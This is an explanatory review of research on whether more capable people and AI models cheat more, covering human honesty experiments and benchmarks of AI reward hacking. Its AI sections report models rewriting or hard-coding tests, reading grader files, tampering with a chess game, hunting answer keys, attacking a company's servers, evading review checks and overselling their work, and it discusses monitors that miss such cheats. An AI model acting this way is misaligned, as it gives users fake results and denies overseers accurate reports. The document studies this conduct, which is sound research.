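This null result now deserves little weight. Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. She denies falsifying data. Journals have retracted the four papers at the centre of that case, which do not include *The Dark Side of Creativity*. Dan Ariely was also an author of one of the four, a 2012 paper on dishonesty. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal has since retracted a second Ariely paper, and that another journal has published an expression of concern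 about whether the results of a 2008 paper on dishonesty can be replicated.

Fosgaard, Hansen and Piovesan (2013), in *Separating Will from Grace*, found the opposite of Ruffle and Tobol's result. Participants with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to cheat. The experiment was designed to separate the effect of knowing that one can cheat from the effect of believing that other people do, which may help explain the different results. Anyone can see how to misreport a die roll, but if participants have to spot a loophole for themselves, the abler ones will find it more often.

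*Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2022) varied who benefited from lying. Participants kept the money they earned in some sessions, and it went to charity in others. The study used both the die-roll method and a "mind game". In a typical mind game, a participant silently picks a number, rolls a die, and earns money by saying that the two match. Even a hidden camera could not expose a lie, because only the participant knows the chosen number.

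There was some evidence that people lied more when the money went to charity, and limited evidence that more intelligent people did so. The researchers consider the results consistent with people caring about their self-image. Someone who would feel like a cheat for pocketing the money may feel generous for giving it away. If more intelligent people do lie more for charity, their honesty in other experiments may partly reflect a lack of good excuses rather than a general reluctance to lie.

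### Skill at lying and willingness to lie

Misreporting a die roll takes almost no skill. Lying in conversation is harder, because the liar has to hold back the truth, invent something plausible and keep track of what the other person knows. Greater cognitive ability could therefore make people better at lying without making them more inclined to lie.

Lying depends partly on skill, even in young children. Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, told 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy while the experimenter wasn't looking. Four in five peeked. Most of the two-year-olds who peeked then confessed, but older children were more likely to deny it. Children with better executive functioning were more likely to lie than others of the same age. Most of those who lied gave themselves away when the experimenter asked what the toy was.

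Lying also depends on understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. The researchers taught some about what other people think and know, and the rest about physical objects. The first group began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Because the researchers changed the children's understanding directly, the result is better evidence of cause than a correlation between ability and lying.

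These results are compatible with brighter schoolchildren cheating less. A two-year-old who confesses may be unable to lie. By school age, nearly every child can tell a simple lie, so differences in willingness and need matter more.

Skill may still help adults with more difficult lies. For instance, an able job applicant might be better at working out which answers an employer wants on a personality test. But in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations*, Schilling, Becker and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

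Intelligence seems to have little to do with manipulative personality. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* combined 48 samples and found no consistent link between general cognitive ability and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others). The results supported neither the "evil genius" idea that more intelligent people are more manipulative nor the theory that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantages.

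Ruffle and Tobol's explanation assumes that people become more honest when they stop to think. Psychologists have tested this by rushing or distracting participants, who should lie more if honesty takes thought, but less if lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people lie more when they have less chance to think. *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) found that people lied more about die rolls when they had to answer quickly. But in *Limited Capacity to Lie* (van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest, 2014), 173 people rolled a die while doing an easy or a demanding mental task, and those with the demanding task reported lower numbers for the roll that determined their pay. A later repeat of one of the time-pressure experiments, with about six times as many participants, found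 that rushing people did not make them cheat more.

Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined the available experiments and found that pushing people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the lie harmed nobody in particular. If 30 in 100 people would normally lie, for example, about 39 would when rushed or distracted. Relying on intuition had no significant effect when the lie harmed a specific person, although fewer experiments had tested this and their results varied widely.

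The mall experiment fits this pattern, because lying took money only from a research budget and the people best at resisting a first impulse lied least. The soldiers fit it less clearly, because leaving early forced comrades to cover their duties, yet higher-scoring soldiers were still more honest.

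## Comparing how often AI models cheat

Cheating is in some ways easier to catch in an AI model than in a person, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tasks, change one sentence of the instructions, and read a record of every command it ran. Most of these studies involve programming, where automatic tests run the model's code and compare the result with the right answer. The model can usually see some of the tests while it works, so it can look for a way to pass them without solving the problem.

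The studies still disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. They define cheating differently and give models different opportunities to cheat.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat on programming tasks that they can't pass honestly. The researchers changed the tests for tasks from two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by breaking these rules, so its cheating rate was the share of tasks it passed.

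The tasks were 103 short puzzles from one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and 349 real bugs in large programs from another, SWE-bench. The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version they changed the expected answer in a single test, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They ran the original human fix for each bug against the altered tests and threw out any task where the fix still passed.

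GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting bug fixes, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of the one-off bug fixes, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. The Claude models are an exception, since the two newer, more capable ones cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The size of the differences also depends on how the researchers altered the tests. GPT-5 cheated far more than o3 on the one-off bug fixes (76% versus 39%) but only slightly more on the conflicting ones (54% versus 49%). The general trend is fairly weak evidence because it comes from only eight models and has such a large exception.

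The measure also mixes willingness to cheat with skill, because it counts only successful attempts. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each try to cheat on 60 of 100 tasks. If 90% of the strong model's attempts succeed and 50% of the weak model's do, their measured cheating rates are 54% and 30%, although they were equally willing to cheat.

The results for tasks of different difficulty suggest that skill does matter. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy than on those of harder tasks. This is the opposite of what one might expect from students, who seem to cheat more on work they are doing badly at. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a difficult task a model may need more time to understand the program, even to find a shortcut.

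Some of the cheats may also be what a user would want. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the cheats were corrections to a faulty test. Correcting a test breaks an explicit instruction, but it is very different from faking a result.

### How much the instructions matter

Zhong and colleagues also tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with looser instructions to 1% with the strictest. The looser versions told models to follow the description and not to change the tests. The loosest also told them to pass every test, which was impossible without violating the description. The strictest told them to stop if they found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not adapt their code to pass it.

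The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. With looser instructions both models cheated on nearly everything, but with the strictest ones the more capable model cheated far less. A few sentences in the instructions can therefore change which model cheats more.

Instructions reduced cheating less on the bug fixes. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting ones with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. The usual set-up kept returning failed work to the model, even though the instructions had told it to stop. When the researchers instead let models end the session by asking for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

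Warnings do not always help this much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents (models that can use tools and run commands) machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. A prompt about producing valid results lowered the cheating rate by only about six percentage points, from above 50%. The difference may be because permission to stop matters more when a task is impossible and the model has no honest solution to submit.

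### Hidden tests and honest mistakes

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend with a different measure. They asked agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers kept back a second set that checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might group some records, while a hidden test might combine two tables, group the result and then filter it. The measure is:

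reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

All the models passed nearly every visible test. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to reward hack more.

However, a program can fail the hidden tests because its author made an honest mistake. Suppose that every program passes all its visible tests. A model cheats on a share c of its projects, and those programs fail every hidden test. Its honest programs fail a share h of the hidden tests. Then:

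gap = c + (1 − c) × h

Imagine a weak model that never cheats but makes many mistakes, and a strong model that makes few mistakes but cheats on one project in ten:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on which it cheats (c) | 0% | 10% |
| Hidden tests its honest programs fail (h) | 35% | 5% |
| Overall visible pass rate | 100% | 100% |
| Overall hidden pass rate | 65% | 85.5% |
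| Gap | 35 points | 14.5 points |

The weak model's gap is more than twice as large, although only the strong model cheated.

Honest mistakes do seem to explain much of the real gap. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent built each feature separately and the features could not share information. They say this agent was not deliberately reward hacking.

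The gap also tended to be wider for longer programs, in which more features have to work together. Showing agents some tests of combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Seeing these tests made little difference on several other projects, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to get right.

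One agent did cheat on the compiler by submitting a program that just stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The researchers' software for managing the run kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. The cheating in the final result therefore came partly from how the software chose among the agent's attempts.

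Even on short puzzles, failing a hidden test often doesn't mean that a model cheated. Gabor and colleagues examined 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough methods that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

SpecBench is good evidence that stronger models write programs that work better. It is much weaker evidence about which models cheat more, because the gap does not separate the rare exploits from the common mistakes.

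### Cheating on problems that models can solve

EvilGenie gives models a chance to cheat on problems that can usually be solved honestly. It uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench puzzles and leaves the test files where an agent can read or edit them. To detect cheating, Gabor and colleagues used AI judges, hidden tests and a check for edited test files, and a person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

Cheating was rare on the 145 puzzles with clear rules. OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5, stored test answers in its code on 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's tool, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. Google's tool did so on none of them, but it once altered the test procedure. The other nine puzzles had faulty tests or tests that rejected some correct answers. OpenAI's tool stored answers for four of these, Anthropic's for three and Google's for two.

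The definition of cheating makes a large difference here too. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted rough methods on 20.7% of the clear puzzles, such as giving the same answer for every large input. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they could be the model's best effort at a problem it could not solve. Counting them would raise Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, but GPT-5's only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

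The researchers then compared ten models using the same software and found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cheating fell as capability rose. ImpossibleBench also found less cheating in newer Claude models. But both comparisons start with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated unusually often on EvilGenie's clear puzzles, so that model alone may explain part of the decline.

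Gabor and colleagues also warn that newer models may now cheat on harder tasks instead, since they can solve more of these puzzles honestly. GPT-5 cheated in 2.3% of attempts in an earlier METR evaluation with more complex tasks, compared with 0.7% on EvilGenie's clear puzzles. Rogero also cites the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which found that models may cheat on harder versions of tasks even if they behave well on the standard ones.

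Even two tests based on the same collection of puzzles can give very different rates. GPT-5 stored answers on 44% of EvilGenie's nine faulty puzzles but cheated on about 0% of ImpossibleBench's altered puzzles when it had a similar set of tools. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 33% and about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to store an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is false. With only nine puzzles, chance could also explain some of the difference.

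### Looking up the answers

Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers fixed years ago, so a model with internet access can sometimes find the fix and copy it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report from the software company Cursor, Jain measured how much this raises scores. Cursor ran each model once with ordinary access and once with most of the internet and the program's history blocked.

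On the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark, the scores of newer Claude models depended more on this access. At the maximum effort setting, blocking it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 percentage points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 points and Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points. GPT models did not show the same rise. At their highest setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

Capability does not explain the whole pattern. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the lowest score with access blocked, yet it lost 7.5 points. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it lost 20.7 points, more than any other model in the study. GPT-5.5 lost more points at higher effort settings (1.1 at medium, 2.6 at high and 3.4 at the highest), perhaps because a model that works for longer has more chances to come across the fix.

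A drop in score greatly understates how often a model looks up answers. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of tasks with ordinary access. Cursor's audit attributed 63% of those successes to a retrieved answer, which is about 55 of every 100 tasks. Yet blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the two runs are comparable, the model could have solved on its own roughly three-quarters of the tasks it looked up, so it often copied answers it did not need.

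By the same reasoning, the tiny drop for Opus 4.6 does not show that it rarely took shortcuts. It had the highest cheating rate of the seven agents in BAITBENCH, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

The rise in Cursor's figures for Claude and the fall in EvilGenie's can both be real. EvilGenie gave its agents no web search, so they could not find a published solution that way. Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating is also debatable. Programmers do it routinely, and Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well a model uses the information around it.

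Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding tool, competes with other companies' models and promotes its own private benchmark. But the worst figure it published was for its own model, so it probably wasn't simply trying to make its product look good.

### Counting attempts and missing some

Counting attempts to cheat avoids rewarding a model for being bad at it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. The tasks permitted hacking only within set limits, and an attempt counted as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited.

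Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and more capable models did not attempt it more often. AISI infers that how companies train their models strongly influences cheating, although the comparison did not vary training independently of other factors. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model tested tried to cheat on programming tasks, even though the researchers had strengthened the environment to prevent cheating. The researchers chose not to rank the models.

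AISI used another AI model to read the records, and it describes its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some attempts to cheat. Models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning. If more capable models disguise cheating better, it could be rising even if the detected rate stays flat. This is the differential detection hypothesis applied to models instead of human offenders.

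ImpossibleBench allows a partial check of how well cheating is detected, because every pass is a cheat. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug fixes. The monitors missed some cheats because they accepted a plausible excuse for the code. Cheating was therefore harder to spot in the more complex work, which companies increasingly give to their most capable models. The figures do not measure how detection changes with the capability of the cheating model.

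METR (2026) raises the same concern about future models, saying it could become more worried if they misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This decline could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both.

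Cheating can also distort the measure of capability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

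| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting the cheats as successes would make the model that cheated most also appear by far the most capable, but the cheating itself would have created this correlation by inflating the score. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly more capable than other leading models, so unusual capability probably does not explain its unusual cheating rate. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

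### Real coding sessions

Models may behave differently when doing a user's work than when taking a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, covers about 8,600 real programming sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers.

An AI judge looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakened or skipped a check on its work without permission, for example by turning off a required review. In "overselling", it described its work as more complete or better tested than the record supported. The judge called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second model challenged every severe verdict.

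| | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion | Overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In SWE-chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of overselling (62% of 37 sessions) and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest (17% of 46 sessions). This suggests that more capable models oversell less, though the samples are small. Monitor evasion did not fall consistently with capability. Its rate was 25% for Haiku 4.5, 6% for Opus 4.5 and 16% for Opus 4.6.

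Transluce warns against comparing the models, because users chose which model to use for each job. An agent can skip a required review only in sessions that have one. One user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules, accounted for almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion. Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, a much larger gap than between any two of the models. These data show that monitor evasion occurs outside tests, but not whether capability makes it more common.

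### More sophisticated cheating

The evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways is much more consistent. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, describes how early systems usually found flaws by trial and error. Newer models reasoned about how the researchers would score them and then took several steps to exploit flaws. For instance, when researchers told models to beat a strong chess program, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tampered with the game.

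Rogero lists more elaborate cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key; it succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

More sophisticated cheating doesn't mean that models cheat more often. A model that edits a test file on 10% of its tasks cheats twice as often as one that breaks into a server on 5%, even though the second model's cheating is more advanced. More capable models also cheat in more sophisticated ways partly because weak models can't carry out long, difficult exploits even if they try. A list of striking incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out the attempts without an incident.

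The forum post suggests that difficult cheats should become more common once models can carry them out, but it leaves open whether the rate would keep rising as models become even more capable. AISI points out that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

### The results side by side

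AISI's result deserves particular weight because it includes failed attempts to cheat and does not count poor programming as cheating, although its monitor may miss some cases. EvilGenie has similar advantages, but stronger models have less need to cheat on its fixed puzzles. Neither study found that cheating rose overall with capability or over time. The studies that did find a rise also found exceptions for particular companies' models.

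| Study | Measure | Models | Opportunity to cheat | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Share of impossible tasks passed | Eight, including GPT-5 and three Claude models | Visible, editable tests that contradict the task | Generally more cheating with capability, but less in newer Claude models than in Sonnet 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible minus hidden pass rate | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Chinese models | Visible tests that check features separately | Smaller gap with capability, but the gap includes honest mistakes |
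| Gabor and colleagues | Share of solutions judged to be reward hacks | Ten in the main comparison | Readable, editable tests on mostly solvable puzzles | No clear trend over time; a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| AISI | Share of attempts with detected cheating | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking tasks with limits that a model can overstep | No correlation with capability |
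| Jain | Score lost when access is blocked | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 | Published fixes online or in the program's history | A rise in newer Claude models, but not in GPT models |
| METR | Detected cheating on software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with earlier public models | Flaws in the test environment and prohibited methods | Highest rate in one recent model; no general trend established |
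| Transluce | Share of real sessions with misbehaviour | Six Claude models in the breakdown by model | Whatever checks and tasks users happened to set | No reliable comparison between models |

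## Separating a model's capability from its training and its task

Zhong et al. and Zhao et al. reported opposite trends, but both compared finished models, which differ in their training as well as their capability. Researchers who study people have to adjust for such differences or find natural comparisons, such as the one between the Swedish brothers, but AI researchers can train small and large versions of the same model in the same way and count how often each one cheats.

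### Larger agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train simple AI agents in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each of nine pairs of rewards, they defined what they wanted (the true reward) but trained the agents on a flawed substitute (the proxy reward). The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

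In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of them it fell abruptly, because agents above a certain size behaved differently. In one traffic simulation, for instance, the agent controlled cars trying to join a highway. The true goal was short journeys, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller agents joined the highway and slowed the other cars a little, while larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

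Suppose ten cars are on the highway, another is waiting to join, and all 11 have ten miles to go. If the car joins, all 11 travel at 50 miles per hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it has to wait, the other ten travel at 60 miles per hour and arrive in 10 minutes, but the waiting car takes an hour. While it waits, the average speed of the 11 cars is 54.5 miles per hour instead of 50, but the average journey takes 14.5 minutes instead of 12.

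Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable by training them for longer or giving them finer control or better information. These changes tended to lower the true reward too. But in four of the nine cases, making the agent larger did not lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents survived longer and so also scored more points, which was the true goal. The agents in this study were much simpler than language models and had not been given any rules to follow.

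### The formula for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did a similar experiment with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Companies often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train a language model to score well with it. If this training goes on too long, the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

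To measure this, the researchers needed to know the true score of every answer, so they let one large reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then trained a language model against each imitation. The true score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the true score. The distance d measures how far training has moved the model's behaviour from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly exploitation reduces them.

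The true score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7, with a gain of 1.36. By d = 7.4 the gain has vanished, and further training lowers the score below its starting value. If β is 0.25 instead, the peak comes at d = 20, with a gain of 5.0.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could train against them for longer before its true score fell. The language model's size made little difference to this. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same.

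Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and caution that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

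### Newer experiments on model size

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that larger models exploited flawed tests much more often. The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on programming problems, using tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. An answer counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but almost none of a complete set. By the end of training, the hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

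Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, with hacking appearing only once a model is large enough to understand what the tests miss. But three model sizes are too few to show a threshold, and the figures fit a steady rise just as well. The hacking rate rose by 18 percentage points per doubling from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 17 points in the next doubling, from 7 to 14 billion.

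Two other experiments from 2026 found no such rise. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using a reward that favoured refusing to answer. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. A reward that also checked for the right answer lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. In a separate test of 8-billion-parameter models with an extreme reward, changing only the training algorithm shifted the hacking rate by more than 20 percentage points.

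Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions, using an AI grader to mark each answer against a checklist. When a model began to earn credit for a checklist item, they checked whether three stronger graders all rejected that credit. With a weak training grader, the rejection rate started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. With a stronger training grader, the rate for the smallest model stayed between 15% and 21%.

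| Study | Sizes compared | What the models could exploit | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Simple agents, up to 10,000-fold | Flawed rewards in simulations | True reward fell in five of nine cases |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Mistakes by a reward model | Almost none |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Loopholes in programming tests | Hacking rose from 8% to 65% |
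| Yao and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | A reward that favoured refusals | Hacking fell from 42.6% to 18.3% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | A lenient grader | Almost none |

The results may conflict partly because some loopholes take more skill than others. Even a tiny model can refuse to answer a question or give a vague answer that a lenient grader accepts, so extra capability doesn't make these hacks easier. Building an object that fools a test takes some programming knowledge, which the smallest Qwen model may have lacked. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, rewards and definitions of hacking.

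Earlier training can also distort these experiments. Most recent models have already been through reinforcement learning when researchers get them, and they may have learned or unlearned some hacks in the process. For this reason, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models from the last generation before such training became standard. The details of the new training matter too. *SimHack* (2026) found that the point at which hacking begins shifts with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, as well as with model size.

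### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Companies do not release their leading models in matched sizes, so researchers have to compare finished products. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies the same set of office-like computer tasks. The models had to clean data and train a simple predictor on it, trace a fault through a long log, speed up a slow program, and rebuild a dataset from fragments. Each task had an honest solution and some shortcuts.

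In one task, a model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder containing the grader's files, found the answers there and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that the script never opened the predictor. The model then submitted invented results and an empty file.

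The exploit rate is the share of attempts in which a model did something like this. Thaman measured it on standard tasks and on harder versions:

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
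| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The instructions did not mention cheating or tell the models to keep out of the grader's folder, so many of these exploits are unintended shortcuts rather than disobedience. In 72% of the cases where a model's written reasoning was visible, the reasoning included an open justification for the exploit, often that it would save effort.

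Fixed rules flagged exploits in a log of everything the model did. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and found that three were not exploits. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged attempts and found no missed exploits.

The small differences in the table mean little. The published margins of error imply about 275 scored attempts per model, so a model with no detected exploits could have a true rate of up to 1.3%. Some of the more detailed figures also can't be simply exploits divided by attempts. Thaman gives DeepSeek-V3 a rate of 0.4% on the data-cleaning tasks, but a single exploit in roughly 70 attempts would be 1.4%. The large gaps, such as the one between 0% and 11.8%, are far too wide to be due to chance.

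### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model, so they share an architecture and initial training on text. They differ in their post-training. According to Thaman, V3's post-training focused on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

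V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% (confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points on each of the four kinds of task. Because the two models share a base, the gap must come from something in their post-training, not from the base's size or the text it learned from.

Reinforcement learning may not explain the difference between R1-Zero and V3, because R1-Zero also skipped the supervised fine-tuning that might have taught it to work in the ordinary way. A clean test would fine-tune two copies of one model identically, then give only one of them reinforcement learning. The description of V3's training as "focused" on fine-tuning also leaves room for some reinforcement learning, so the comparison may be between more and less of it. R1-Zero also solved slightly more tasks than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%), so the two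 models are not perfectly matched in capability.

Thaman notes the same pattern at the other companies. OpenAI's reasoning models, which had extensive reinforcement learning, exploited more than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. At Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which leans more towards reasoning, exploited more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes the DeepSeek result less likely to be a fluke.

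However, Thaman could directly check the training of only the DeepSeek pair. At OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the model trained with more reinforcement learning also solved more tasks, so these comparisons don't separate training from capability. Anthropic's models do separate the two, and the more capable Anthropic model cheated less.

### Working out the correlations

The success rates in Thaman's table serve as a rough measure of capability, so they can show whether exploits rise with it. To find the correlation between the two columns, one takes each model's distance from the average in each column:

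r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's success rate, y is its exploit rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. OpenAI's five models average 84.3% for success and 7.0% for exploits:

| Model | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.8 | −6.1 | 29.28 |
| o1 | 2.4 | −0.2 | −0.48 |
| o3-mini | −1.7 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| o4-mini | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 17.28 |

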